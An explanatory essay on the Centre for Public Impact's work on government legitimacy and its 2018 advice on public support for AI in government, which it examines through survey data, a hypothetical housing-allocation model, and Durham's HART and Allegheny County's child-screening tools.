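# The Centre for Public Impact on legitimacy and algorithmic decisions in government

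## What did the Centre for Public Impact mean by the legitimacy of government?

The Centre for Public Impact (CPI) is a non-profit foundation that works with governments to improve results for citizens. Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, founded it in 2015. In 2017 and 2018 CPI ran a project called Finding Legitimacy, on why people support or distrust their governments. In October 2018 it applied the findings to artificial intelligence in a five-point action plan for governments that want public support for using it.

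In CPI's *Why you cannot fix legitimacy but you can mend it*, Nadine Smith, then its global director of marketing and communications, defined legitimacy as "the broad reservoir of support" that a government needs to achieve better outcomes for people. CPI keeps nearly the same wording on its current page, *Building government legitimacy*, but now also uses the term "earned legitimacy".

CPI and BCG worked together from the start. In June 2015 CPI hosted a breakfast for public leaders at a summit on Africa. The World Economic Forum's *How can governments make more of an impact?* (2015) described both the breakfast and BCG's index of how well countries turn wealth into well-being. In 2016 CPI still named BCG as its funder, and a BCG associate later contributed to the legitimacy project.

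### The Public Impact Fundamentals

CPI took its use of the word "legitimacy" from a model of government performance that it published in *The Public Impact Fundamentals* in October 2016. CPI traced successful policies to legitimacy, policy and action, and split each into three elements. Legitimacy consists of public confidence, stakeholder engagement and the commitment of political leaders. Policy needs clear objectives, evidence and feasibility. Action, the work of turning a policy into real effects, depends on management, measurement and aligned interests among the people who carry it out.

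In CPI's model, more people comply voluntarily with a government they support, so it can rely less on coercion and monitoring. Its policies therefore cost less to run and succeed more often. CPI gives the example of New Zealand's vaccination campaign against meningococcal B, which began in 2004 after an epidemic had killed nearly 250 people. Health officials started in the areas at highest risk, showed that the vaccine was safe and effective there, and then extended the campaign to the rest of the country. Most people accepted the need for the programme, and by 2007 the epidemic was over.

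CPI built the model from academic writing and 216 cases of public policy around the world. Scholars at the Hertie School of Governance in Berlin then tested it on independent case studies. They scored each case on the nine elements, judged its impact separately, and found that higher scores correlated with greater impact. This gives the model some support, but it does not show that the elements caused the impact. A policy that visibly works tends to win public confidence, and someone scoring a policy they know succeeded may rate its preparation more generously.

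In 2016 CPI thought action was the part that governments most often neglected. By the following year Smith had singled out legitimacy as "often the least understood". She thought this was partly because people confuse legitimacy with an electoral mandate, when much of what shapes support happens between elections. Legitimacy is also hard to measure, since there is no direct measure of it and support may rest on economic security in one country and on old institutions and codes of conduct in another. The subject is also emotional, which in Smith's experience officials dislike.

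Governments from Mexico to Singapore had spent a decade expanding freedom-of-information laws and publishing data, yet in the 2017 Edelman Trust Barometer, an annual international survey, only 41% of people said they trusted their government to do what is right. CPI took this as a sign that openness had failed to raise trust. The figure does not prove this, since trust might have fallen further without the openness, but it explains why CPI looked for a remedy other than publishing more data.

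### How CPI gathered its evidence

According to GovInsider's *Why should governments build better relationships with citizens?*, CPI launched Finding Legitimacy in May 2017. It began with a global discussion paper, *What drives legitimacy in government?*, in which CPI raised questions and deliberately left them unanswered. But Smith wrote in the launch post, *Finding legitimacy*, that CPI's research had already linked people's feelings about legitimacy to trust, fairness, values and democracy.

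A roundtable in London followed on 15 June 2017, a week after a British general election. In CPI's summary of the *Finding Legitimacy Roundtable* (2017), Smith listed sixteen people. Three worked for CPI, and most of the others came from government communications, think tanks, consultancies and technology firms. Larry Kamener, CPI's chairman, suggested a test of legitimacy based on whether citizens see a government's mistake as further proof of incompetence or as something it will learn from. On this reading, the "reservoir" is a stock of goodwill that a government draws on when things go badly.

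To get beyond such circles, CPI recruited "regional champions" to bring together mixed groups, "from taxi drivers to senior civil servants", and to collect opinions and case studies. *Introducing the Finding Legitimacy regional champions* lists an innovation agency in Mexico, a youth co-operative in the London borough of Lambeth, a civic education group in India, the Public Policy Forum in Canada and, in Brussels, an adviser at the European Commission's in-house think tank. Smith covered Singapore herself, with a seminar and a breakfast at a conference for officials.

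The groups were small. Fourteen people from universities, NGOs, industry and government met in Mexico City, according to *Making Mexico's government more legitimate* (2017). CPI counted twenty young people, aged 16 to 24, at a Lambeth youth centre. The New Delhi *#FindingLegitimacy roundtable* (2017) drew just over twenty people, including artists, IT workers, a former serviceman and a municipal councillor. Twenty young Indigenous Canadians chose their own topics at the *#FindingLegitimacy roundtable* in Regina (2017). The Brussels *#FindingLegitimacy roundtable* (2017) brought officials together with campaigners, but CPI gave no headcount. Including the London roundtable, the gatherings CPI counted total about ninety people in four countries. CPI's programme manager, Magdalena Kuenkel, also mentioned a survey in *Becoming a more human government* (2018), but didn't give its size or its questions.

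Conversations like these are good for finding out what bothers people and how they describe it. In *A tale of two cities in building legitimacy with young minority groups* (2017), Smith recounts a complaint that few questionnaires would have turned up. Young people in Brixton and Regina told Smith that they felt over-consulted and under-valued, and that they wanted to know what came of a conversation with officials after it ended.

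However, CPI cannot tell how common a view is from ninety people invited by partner organisations. It also cannot compare countries, because it heard from teenagers in one place and civil servants in another. In a British radio interview about the report, which CPI published, Smith said it was striking how similar the concerns were everywhere. Some of that similarity may come from the project itself. For example, the Indian hosts were already using CPI's phrase about a reservoir of public support when they introduced themselves as champions.

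### The five behaviours

CPI published its report, *Finding a more human government*, in March 2018 and launched it at the OECD's integrity and anti-corruption forum in Paris. In the introduction, excerpted by The Living Library, a digest of work on governance, CPI said it was not offering a "definitive model for legitimacy", only the common themes in what it had heard. Kuenkel stated those themes more firmly, as five things a government must do.

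A government must work with people towards a shared vision. In Mexico City, one participant complained that "there is currently no notion of where to go", and the group concluded that citizens who do not know where the government is heading cannot hold it to account for getting there. Kuenkel gives Seoul as a good example. The city wanted to become a digital leader, and poorer residents received second-hand smartphones so that they could use its free wifi and have a say.

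Empathy comes next, as a skill that officials can learn. In Bangladesh, the prime minister's office had officials of every rank try public services as users. Kuenkel told senior officials at a summit in Singapore about a little-used clinic for the poor, an example the Global Government Forum reported in *Winning citizens' trust* (2018). Visits rose steeply once the clinic had a waiting room, because patients no longer had to queue where others could see them. An LSE blog post (2017) also describes empathy as the first guiding principle of Bangladesh's reforms. In *Advancing Public Service Innovation Through Empathy*, Ehsan, Hossain and colleagues drew on qualitative research to credit the training with considerable progress in service innovation. This is reasonable evidence that empathy training improves services, but CPI largely assumed that better services also make people more willing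 to support the government.

CPI used "authentic connection" to mean that a government should look and sound like the people it works for. That calls for a more diverse civil service whose members spend time in the places they serve, and for leaders who admit mistakes and say plainly what they cannot do. Smith's example of failure was the June 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower, a London housing block. In her account for CPI, the local authority was able to act but did not know how to communicate with the victims or show any feeling, and the loss of trust spread to central government. Paul Huijts, the top official in the Dutch prime minister's ministry, supported the point about candour at the Singapore summit, saying that a surprising number of people accept a refusal if someone takes their problem seriously.

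The fourth behaviour is to let the public scrutinise government. Kansas City, Missouri, publishes its performance on an online dashboard, and its mayor answers for progress on the city's goals at regular public "Stat Meetings", where residents can ask questions and submit ideas. The meetings matter more to CPI's argument than the dashboard. Smith told the summit that publishing data was a "minimum requirement", and that people also want to hear who influences a decision and what stage it has reached. Some participants in the Mexico City group had thought that open-government schemes gave only an illusion of openness, because people who distrust a government also distrust its data, and few Mexicans could access the data or understand it anyway.

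Finally, a government must value citizens' voices and respond to them. CPI's fullest example is Melbourne, where 43 randomly selected residents met over six weekends, questioned experts and recommended how the city should spend A$5 billion over ten years. The council put most of their ideas into its final financial plan. Portugal ran a national participatory budget, in which citizens of every region proposed projects for national funds and voted on them. In both cases people could see what their contribution had changed, which the young people in Brixton and Regina could not.

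Kuenkel says that CPI looked for places where cooperation between people and government had produced good outcomes. The examples therefore show that the behaviours are possible, but not how often a government behaves this way and gains nothing. Several of the best examples are also municipal, as John Manzoni, then chief executive of the British civil service, pointed out in Singapore: "You're talking about legitimacy at a local level." He added that on national questions there is sometimes no perfect answer and a government just has to decide. Portugal's budget is a partial counterexample, though sharing out money among local projects is much easier than setting a retirement age.

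### Do people judge the process as well as the result?

Kuenkel wrote that good outcomes are not enough to build legitimacy, because people also care how officials reach a decision, what evidence they use and who has influenced them. This idea runs through all five behaviours, and the Brussels group agreed with it. If it is right, a government can achieve good results and still lose support because of how it made its decisions.

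CPI's own later evidence is more mixed. In 2019 it surveyed more than 2,000 Americans, this time a representative sample, and published the results in 2020 as *The foundation of America's legitimacy in the eyes of its communities*. It sorted respondents into four groups by their trust in government, which it used as a proxy for legitimacy. The two middle groups, one mostly Democratic and the other mostly Republican, valued transparency and accountability for decisions. The groups with the lowest and highest trust tended to look only at final results, and the low-trust group alone made up about a fifth of the population. So the claim doesn't hold for everyone, at least in the United States, and the exceptions include the people whose trust a government would most need to win back.

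Amanda Greene, a political philosopher at University College London, gave CPI a more precise account of what people judge. In *Competence, fairness, and caring*, she argues that a government is legitimate only if people see it as capable, impartial, and sincerely concerned for each person's welfare. Strength in one does not make up for a lack of another. Her example is a concern raised by the head of Ofgem, the British energy regulator, that as richer households install solar panels, energy becomes cleaner and cheaper on average but poorer households pay relatively more. The regulator could look competent and caring but still lose legitimacy because the result looks unfair.

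Competence, fairness and caring can also conflict. A police force short of money may stay effective by ending home visits to victims, but those visits were what made it seem to care. Compared with this account, the five behaviours seem unbalanced. They are largely about caring and partly about fairness, but they hardly involve competence, presumably because CPI had already covered it under policy and action.

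Greene also defines support more narrowly, excluding enthusiasm based on celebrity or tribal loyalty, because support amounts to legitimacy only if it enables a government to deliver benefits to all. CPI's reservoir of support has no such exclusion. Both accounts still base legitimacy on perception, however, and Greene accepts the awkward consequence that a government may be competent, fair and caring by objective standards and get no credit for it.

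### Support and the right to decide

Political philosophers often use the word legitimacy to mean an authority's right to decide at all. This is normative legitimacy, and it does not follow from popularity. Watts (2020), in *Is it possible to govern well in the age of populism*, combines this idea with trust, defining a legitimate government as one that has justly acquired its power and that people trust to use it. CPI kept only the part about trust. In the launch post, Smith noted that debates about legitimacy tend to be about whether it is right for a government to be in power. He set that question aside and added that CPI made no assumptions about what type of government achieves legitimacy. Even the 2016 model, which mentions a right to rule, is about whether people accept that right, and they can be mistaken.

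The high-trust group in the American survey shows that public support for a government differs from its right to decide. Members of this group support the government because they believe it has delivered for them, and CPI found that they set no conditions on how it does so. If such a government cancelled an election and went on delivering, it would keep their support, but on any democratic view it would have lost its right to decide. CPI saw the danger and described the group as "vulnerable to populism and undemocratic appeals", but it cannot express that worry through its own definition of legitimacy.

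Canada presents the opposite difficulty. *A case study in legitimacy*, an article for CPI on mines and pipelines, distinguishes the reservoir of support from "legitimacy in its legal sense", meaning the jurisdiction to approve a project. Many Indigenous people dispute that jurisdiction. Rhonda Moore of the Public Policy Forum, which co-hosted the Regina meeting, argued in CPI's *12 Top Tips* that reconciliation is impossible while the Crown holds all the power and First Nations have none, and called for a "total restart". More empathy and better consultation might well persuade some First Nations people to support Ottawa's decisions, but would not settle whether Ottawa had the jurisdiction to make them.

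## What did it tell governments to do about AI?

CPI started advising governments on AI while it was still collecting opinions on legitimacy, and its first advice was to get started. Its September 2017 working paper, *Destination unknown*, covers four capabilities officials could use. Predictive analysis estimates what is likely to happen, detection picks out cases such as suspected fraud, computer vision interprets images, and natural language processing works with written or spoken language.

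CPI also named three risks. Governments might misuse AI, AI might change how government "looks, thinks and acts", and governments might lose legitimacy if they kept falling behind other organisations in using it. The paper ends by recommending that departments work out what they need, build the necessary skills and technology, and adapt their culture, regulations and laws. CPI added a note in 2023 that parts of the paper no longer represent its position.

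In CPI's *Rising to the challenge* (2017), CPI fellow Joel Tito argued that falling behind on AI can threaten a government's legitimacy, because people see what companies do with AI and may think less of a government whose services are far worse than they could be. He concluded that governments should start using AI at once, particularly where the risks to citizens are limited. In a keynote speech published as CPI's *Government and the approaching AI horizon*, the speaker went further and said that a government has a "moral obligation" to use AI fully if it improves services, but warned that AI also gives governments "terrifying new ways to coerce us".

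Tito said that governments might lose legitimacy by avoiding AI, but cited none that had lost support that way. The idea has lasted, and the OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* also covers the risks of inaction. But the argument assumes that people judge a government mostly by the quality of its services, whereas CPI's March 2018 report stressed that they also care how it makes decisions. By autumn 2018, CPI was putting much more weight on public support.

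### The legitimacy gap

CPI introduced the term "legitimacy gap" in *Waving the flag for legitimate AI in government*, ahead of a roundtable at the Tallinn Digital Summit, a meeting of digitally advanced governments in Estonia. The gap is the distance between what AI can do and what people, including policymakers, frontline staff and the general public, are comfortable with.

The article opens with Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, known as the Red Flag Act, which required someone to walk at least sixty yards ahead of an early motor vehicle with a red flag and limited the vehicle to 2 miles per hour. Parliament replaced the law in 1896, allowing 12 to 14 miles per hour, and later raised the limit again as people got used to cars. CPI expected critics to call its own advice pointless flag-waving that would slow down a safe technology. It replied that governments which don't build support early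 will "store up public concern and anxiety for tomorrow", and it gave the flag wavers some credit for modern cars.

This reading of the history is shaky because CPI gives no evidence that the flags made anyone more comfortable. People may instead have got used to vehicles that were improving anyway. The Act was also a legal restriction, while CPI was calling for open conversation, a shared vision and chances for people to debate possible uses of AI.

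The definition also has a problem, because a government can close the gap either by making people more comfortable or by doing less with AI. CPI wanted an open discussion of the risks and how to reduce them, but its stated aim was to unlock the technology's benefits, which makes discomfort look like an obstacle. People sometimes have good reason to be uncomfortable, and then the government should not try to close the gap.

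### What BCG's survey found

CPI's evidence of public unease came from a survey of over 13,000 internet users in 30 countries by BCG, its founder. In CPI's *How governments can secure legitimacy for their AI systems* (2018), Margot Gagliani reported that around 30% were strongly concerned that the moral and ethical issues of AI remained unresolved, and 35% were very concerned about its potential impact on jobs. Danny Buerkli, CPI's programme director, added in *It's time to demystify the use of AI in government* that 51% of respondents disagreed with using AI to decide guilt in a criminal trial.

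BCG published the full results the following March. By then the sample had passed 14,000 and the figure for ethical concern was 32%. *The Citizen's Perspective on the Use of AI in Government* (Carrasco, Mills and colleagues, 2019) gives the net support (the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed) for thirteen uses of AI.

| Use of AI by government | Net support (percentage points) |
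|---|---|
| Predicting traffic problems and rerouting vehicles | +60 |
| Matching job seekers with jobs | +53 |
| Identifying fraud in government services | +39 |
| Deciding eligibility for welfare and the amount | +23 |
| Deciding eligibility for visas | +19 |
| Recommending medical treatment | +10 |
| Making parole decisions | −15 |
| Deciding guilt in a criminal trial | −22 |

Only the two uses in criminal justice had more opponents than supporters. The survey therefore supports CPI's claim that people worry more as AI moves into sensitive areas, but it is weaker evidence of general anxiety. Carrasco and colleagues described overall concern as "lower than expected". They suggested this was because governments had only begun to adopt AI, or because people knew little about the risks. On a typical use, about one respondent in five neither agreed nor disagreed.

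The comparison between countries is harder to interpret. Support for AI was higher where people trusted their government more, which fits CPI's theory. Trust statistically accounts for 56% of the variation in support across the 21 countries in BCG's chart. But support was also higher in countries with more perceived corruption, and Carrasco and colleagues suggested that people there may prefer a computer's decision to an official's. If that's right, some of the support for AI comes from distrust of officials, which is nearly the opposite of CPI's reservoir of support. This is difficult to settle because the sample covered only internet users. In poorer countries, they probably include a disproportionate share of young people and city dwellers, the groups that liked AI most.

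BCG is also paid to advise governments, so it had a commercial interest in their demand for AI. The figures are old, too. BCG (2026) repeated the survey with 48,500 people in 44 countries, and BCG announced that 64% use AI at least weekly. Far fewer of the people surveyed in 2018 can have used AI that often.

### The five-point action plan

CPI launched its main report on the subject, *How to make AI work in government and for people* (2018), at the Tallinn summit that October. CPI wanted the report to help governments bring AI into sensitive areas "and take people with them". Gagliani summarised its five-point plan.

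CPI first tells governments to understand and empathise with the real needs of end-users, who may be citizens or frontline workers. As ITS International reported it, governments should solve people's actual problems rather than "some pretend problem just to use AI". This point draws on two of the five behaviours, empathy and authentic connection. However, the summary's only concrete proposal is to involve frontline staff as co-designers from the start. The user of a public AI system is often an official rather than the person being scored, so a team could do everything CPI asks here without meeting anyone the system scores.

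CPI also advised governments to focus on specific, doable tasks, such as sending a citizen's query to the right office. Gagliani expected AI to automate parts of jobs and only rarely replace whole roles, which would give staff more time for creative work and for citizens. CPI made the same argument in response to the survey's finding on jobs.

CPI's third point is AI literacy. It says civil servants should learn to spot possible uses, and frontline workers should keep reassessing whether they can trust a system's conclusions. It also wants governments to encourage public debate with help from the media, schools, cultural institutions and civil society groups. This is somewhat connected to public scrutiny, since people need to understand AI to examine it. But Gagliani wrote that the aim was to "spread the word about AI", which sounds more like promotion.

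CPI also told governments to keep maintaining and improving their systems, because technology, data, policy and law all change. They should plan for this from the start and manage the risks that could make a system fail. CPI was concerned that one failure could damage support for AI in general, including for systems that work well.

The last point, "extended scrutiny", draws on the behaviours of enabling scrutiny and valuing citizens' voices. Governments should listen to individuals and civil society groups, put systems online for them wherever possible, and invite outsiders to examine the design and the low-level code. Gagliani said the aim was for systems to be "seen as technically sound and free of discrimination or bias". The word "seen" matters because a biased system can look fair to people who have not examined it closely.

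Only the first and last points of the plan are clearly based on the five behaviours. The points about narrow tasks and maintenance are about competence, which the behaviours had largely left out, and they improve the plan. The plan omits a shared vision, the first of the behaviours, although CPI had called for one in its article on the legitimacy gap.

### Openness and conversation

CPI wanted outsiders to be able to see a system's data, reasoning and code. Someone who has lost a benefit needs to know what information the benefits office holds about them and why it led to that decision. The code would mean little to most claimants, but a specialist could use it to find a fault that affects thousands of people.

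Openness has practical limits. In a collection of advice that the Centre for Public Impact (CPI) gathered from leaders around the world, Liz Carolan of the Open Data Charter, which promotes open government data, said that much depends on whether companies will share the data behind their systems. Carrasco and colleagues noted that it may be impossible to work out how some complex models reach a recommendation. CPI's phrase "wherever possible" allows for both problems, but a reluctant department could easily use it as an excuse. CPI itself found openness difficult. Its report includes case studies of tax systems in several OECD countries, but CPI withheld the countries' names because the topic was sensitive.

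People first have to know that a system exists. In *AI*, Rensch (2018) reported CPI's complaint that governments were not telling citizens where they used AI or might use it. Buerkli wanted governments to develop AI "with citizens rather than to them".

In CPI's *Finding Legitimacy in the age of AI* (2018), published in the week of the summit, Walter Pasquarelli suggested dividing everyday conversations with government by type, because people may not feel that a government is listening if a machine answers them. An AI system could handle requests for information about a regulation, but people who want to voice a concern, such as job losses or rising crime in their district, should talk to a human. Automating routine enquiries would give officials more time for those conversations.

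The idea is sensible and easy to try, but the two types are hard to keep apart. Someone who asks a chatbot when a payment will arrive may be about to say that they cannot pay the rent. The system would need to detect this and pass the person on, but Pasquarelli did not explain how. Pasquarelli also worried that people would soon be unable to tell whether they were talking to a machine, and gave Google Duplex, an automated telephone assistant, as an example.

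Pasquarelli also saw a need for feedback mechanisms and took up a proposal from Doteveryone, a British think tank, for an independent body where people could raise concerns about digital technology. Doteveryone had found that 60% of people in the UK liked the idea. One reason was that so many departments and regulators shared responsibility for technology that people did not know whom to approach.

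### An invented case: the housing list

Suppose a council has 3,000 households waiting for social housing and 200 homes to let each year. It wants a model to score and rank the applications.

Following the first point of CPI's plan, the council begins by asking its housing officers what they need. They may say that ranking takes them little time and that they spend most of their day chasing missing documents. In that case the council should build a tool that checks documents rather than one that ranks applicants. Applicants might have a different complaint, perhaps that nobody tells them where they are on the list, but the council will only hear it if it asks them too.

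Suppose the council still wants the ranking. The task is specific and doable, so it passes the Centre for Public Impact's second test, even though the result determines who gets a home. The council must also decide what the score should reward, such as medical need, overcrowding, time on the list or the risk of homelessness. In advice collected by CPI, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil said that a company usually uses an algorithm to increase profit, but that it is not clear what a government is optimising. Councillors and residents should settle this before anyone builds a model, and a shared vision would have been most useful here.

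The other points help once the system is running. Trained officers question scores that look wrong. When the council changes its rules on disability, the maintenance team updates the model to match. The council publishes the code. A tenants' group discovers that the model marks people down for moving often, which penalises those who have fled domestic violence, and the council removes that factor.

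A mother of three might have a record that lists only one child because of a typing error. She should be 150th on the list, but the model puts her 600th. At 200 homes a year, she would wait about three years for a home instead of getting one this year, even if nobody joined the list ahead of her. The code is sound and open to everyone, but the error in her record still gives her the wrong score.

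CPI's plan would help her find the mistake. Gagliani wrote that people should be able to see the data and reasoning of systems that affect them, and to raise concerns about whether they are correct. But the summary doesn't say who must reply to her or how quickly. It also doesn't say whether an officer can overrule the score, who would hear an appeal, or what the council owes her if her home has already gone to someone else.

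Part of this problem, as Tito had noticed in 2017, is that accountability ultimately depends on being able to punish a person at fault, such as a grossly negligent doctor, and nobody can punish an algorithm. People at the council still chose the model, typed in the record and offered the home to another family. The council could make a named official responsible for each decision, but CPI's summary does not recommend this.

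Other proposals come closer to a remedy. BCG recommended checks on AI systems and ways for citizens to raise concerns, and wanted governments to publish how good the systems' recommendations are. *The Inscrutable Code?*, a legal paper on automated government in the United Kingdom, proposes requiring public bodies to assess a system's likely effects before they buy it or while they design it. It also proposes that courts reviewing a decision get an audit of the algorithm, as part of a public body's existing duty to be candid with them. An audit would help a judge understand how the model had ranked the mother, but a housing officer with the power to correct the list would fix a typing error much more quickly.

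### Scrutiny, experiments and when to stop

Near the end of her summary, Gagliani warned that governments "must not focus on risk management at the expense of experimentation" when they buy and introduce technology. Flood (2018), in *If citizens don't see your AI as legitimate*, presented this as advice to take risks while trying to prove to citizens that the systems are there to help them. The warning is surprising because Gagliani had also told governments to be "very circumspect" about AI's future direction and to manage the risks of failure.

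A government can follow both pieces of advice. A council, for example, can run a small trial in public, where outsiders may spot a problem before it does much harm. Carrasco and colleagues described a Swiss plan to use an algorithm to assign asylum seekers to the regions where they were most likely to find work, and then to compare their employment with that of others who arrived at the same time. They said governments should publicise pilots like this and report the results. A government can also experiment freely where mistakes do little harm and be strict elsewhere, which was more or less Tito's advice in 2017.

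However, the 2018 summary does not limit the call for experiments to low-risk uses, and CPI's report was about bringing AI into sensitive areas. A housing manager could reasonably read the summary as permission to test the ranking model on real applicants, who have no other list to join. The summary also leaves open what happens if scrutiny reveals a serious fault. If the tenants' group finds one, CPI expects the council to listen, but nobody outside the council can make it stop using the model.

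CPI's fear of too much caution had some basis. BCG's *Trust Imperative 5.0* (2026), written with CPI and the software company Salesforce, draws on about twenty interviews and on policy documents from ten countries. Interviewees described heavy checks on simple, low-risk uses of AI, and one agency had found 71 points at which different teams asked for the same or nearly the same information. The interviewees included officials and technology vendors, who have to do the paperwork and so may notice its burden more than its benefits. On its page about the report, CPI disputes that governments must trade safety for speed. It recommends making it easier to sort uses by risk and making accountability clearer, both of which would have improved the 2018 plan.

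Sorting uses by risk still does not tell a government which ones to rule out, and Gagliani's summary does not name any. Buerkli cited the majority against AI deciding guilt in a trial, but he concluded that governments must earn trust or face a backlash, without saying they should keep AI out of the verdict. If public support is the only test, any use becomes acceptable once enough people accept it. Most residents might be happy with a housing model that works for them, even if it regularly fails the few families whose records are wrong. In the advice CPI collected, its co-chairman, Michael Barber, had asked for more than public support. He wanted an ethical framework for AI, because without one "it could run away from us".

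## Did the tools it studied, and its advice on openness, hold up?

The Centre for Public Impact published four case studies with its October 2018 report. One covered a tool that police in Durham, in northeast England, used to assess suspects, and another covered a tool that helped child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which families to investigate. The third covered tax collection in several unnamed OECD countries, and the fourth covered software that sorted freedom-of-information requests or analysed citizens' feedback in countries such as Britain and Singapore. The last two don't identify a particular system, which leaves the policing and child welfare tools to examine. Both have a long public record.

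### Sorting suspects in Durham

Durham Constabulary and criminologists at Cambridge built the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to advise custody officers, who decide what happens to people after an arrest. According to the University of Cambridge, the researchers installed it in mid-2016. They had trained it on about 104,000 past custody records, each with a two-year follow-up. It used 34 predictors (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, 2018). Most were about the suspect's criminal history, and others included age, gender and home area. HART used a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees into one forecast.

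HART put each suspect into one of three groups according to what they were likely to do in the next two years. High-risk suspects were likely to commit a serious new offence, such as murder, robbery or a sexual crime, moderate-risk suspects a less serious one, and low-risk suspects none. Durham was most interested in the moderate group because its members, unlike those in the high-risk group, could join Checkpoint, a programme that deals with the causes of offending and offers an alternative to prosecution.

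The builders deliberately made HART overestimate risk because they thought it much worse to give a low rating to someone who then committed a serious violent offence than to rate a harmless person too high. Geoffrey Barnes, one of the Cambridge researchers, said HART was 98% accurate at avoiding those mistaken low ratings. Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, call this preference a value judgement inside the model. They argue that false alarms are easier to accept when they lead to extra protection for a possible victim than when they lead to detention. In Durham, a false alarm could mean that someone lost the chance to avoid prosecution.

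Writing for the Centre for Public Impact in 2018, Danny Buerkli called HART's introduction "comparatively thoughtful and deliberate". He liked that the police had published details of the model and set it up as an experiment, with an external review of its effectiveness by Cambridge. But Cambridge researchers had built the model, and Barnes later oversaw the study of its accuracy, so the review was external only to the police force. CPI's own plan also called for outsiders to examine the code of public systems, but as far as Kent and colleagues know, HART's source code is not public.

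Publishing the code might not have helped much. Oswald and colleagues counted over 4.2 million decision points in the model, each dependent on the ones before it. They wrote that the police could release all of this, but that understanding it would take a huge amount of time.

Their main concern was legal. They accepted that police might try an unproven algorithm, provided the trial was controlled and time-limited. They proposed a checklist called ALGO-CARE, which covers, among other things, whether an officer still makes the decision, whether any intrusion on privacy is necessary and proportionate, how people find out that the police used a tool on them, and whether an expert can explain the result. They also wanted to keep algorithms out of some decisions entirely, such as those affecting the right to life or the basics of a fair trial. This goes further than CPI's plan, which ruled out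 no uses. These limits are also notable because Barnes and Sheena Urwin, Durham's head of criminal justice, helped write the paper.

### How well did HART predict?

An early validation tested HART on just under 15,000 custody records from 2013 that were not used to build the model. HART put 62.8% of them in the right group, but only 52.7% of those for people who went on to commit a serious offence. This is compatible with Barnes's 98% if HART put most of the serious offenders it misclassified in the moderate group rather than the low one. Those people would then have qualified for Checkpoint.

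In the two-year pilot, HART and the officers it was advising both made forecasts for people brought into custody between September 2016 and October 2017, and the researchers checked the outcomes two years later. Thompson (2022) reported in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* that HART was right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2%. HART had a clearer lead on low-risk forecasts, with 78.8% correct against the officers' 66.5%. Barnes, whose report was preliminary, also valued HART's consistency, since officers each develop their own rules.

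Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* compares HART's overall accuracy to a coin flip. That is too harsh, because a random guess among three groups would be right about a third of the time. But if around half of suspects belonged in the moderate group, an officer could have come close to HART's accuracy by putting every suspect in that group.

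Fair Trials, which campaigns for a ban on such tools, also published figures on how widely Durham had used HART. Between 2016 and 2021 the police made 22,265 assessments of 12,200 people, and 3,292 of the assessments gave a high-risk result. The figures for the three risk groups add up to 400 more than the total, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. Durham has not released the number of people it then charged or sent to Checkpoint, so nobody outside the force can tell how much the scores affected those decisions. It is also unclear whether suspects knew about the scores.

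The police had also fed HART postcode profiles bought from Experian, a data company, with labels such as "Asian Heritage" and "Crowded Kaleidoscope". Research on HART in 2017 had already warned of a feedback loop. If police concentrate on postcodes that the model rates as risky, they make more arrests there, and those arrests lead the next version of the model to rate the same postcodes as riskier.

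Thompson dates the end of HART to September 2020, while Fair Trials and Kent and colleagues put it in 2021. Durham's stated reason, which all three report, was the resources needed to keep refining and refreshing the model to meet ethical and legal standards. The force did not blame the loss of public support that CPI had feared.

### Scoring families in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used its Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone reports possible neglect, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. The tool gives the family a score from 1 to 20 based on county records, such as earlier reports, time in jail and mental health treatment. State law requires an investigation of every report of physical or sexual abuse, so the score doesn't affect how those reports are screened.

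Allegheny County says the current score reflects the chance that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years. An earlier version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, but the county dropped that prediction because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. Removal is a more serious outcome, but it still depends on what officials and courts do as well as on what happens in the home.

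If the score is 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16, the screener sees a high-risk alert and the software selects an investigation by default. Supervisors can override that default and regularly do. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

The county was open with specialists, publishing the tool's methodology, evaluations of the tool, and an ethical analysis with its own response (Allegheny County, 2019). The county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* summarises that analysis, in which Tim Dare of the University of Auckland and Eileen Gambrill of the University of California, Berkeley, found the tool ethically appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches.

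Their case therefore depends heavily on accuracy, and the first impact evaluation had mixed results. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared about 31,000 children reported before the tool was introduced with 34,000 reported after. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if it led to further action or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. By this measure, decisions to investigate became more accurate, but the gain partly faded, and did so faster for Black children. Decisions not to investigate may have become slightly less accurate. The tool was also meant to make screeners more consistent. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found no significant change in consistency, but with only 11 screeners to compare, they could easily have missed one.

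### Did the tool widen the racial gap?

*An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns*, published by the Associated Press in April 2022, reported research by a Carnegie Mellon University team. From August 2016 to May 2018, the tool's scores marked 32.5% of Black children reported for neglect for a "mandatory" investigation, compared with 20.8% of white children. Screeners disagreed with the scores about a third of the time. Erin Dalton, the county's director of human services, did not dispute the figures but called the research a "hypothetical scenario" because staff can overrule the tool. When the county objected that the data were old, the team repeated the analysis with newer data and reached many of the same conclusions.

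Dalton was right that the scores are not the final decisions. The Carnegie Mellon team itself found that the share of Black families investigated had not changed after the county introduced the tool, because screeners reduced the disparity in the scores. But this is a limited defence of the tool, since it relies on staff to correct the tool's results.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, measured the gap between Black and white children before and after the tool's introduction in August 2016. Their method attributes a change in the gap to the tool, provided that the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Among children with the same score, the gap in investigation rates fell by 2.7 percentage points, or 46%. Among investigated children, the gap in removals from home fell by about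 3 percentage points, or roughly 70%. The results for removals were similar when they used reports that the county must investigate by law as a comparison group.

Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they built the tool. The Associated Press reported that an earlier, unpublished analysis by the developers had found no statistically significant effect on the gap in investigations.

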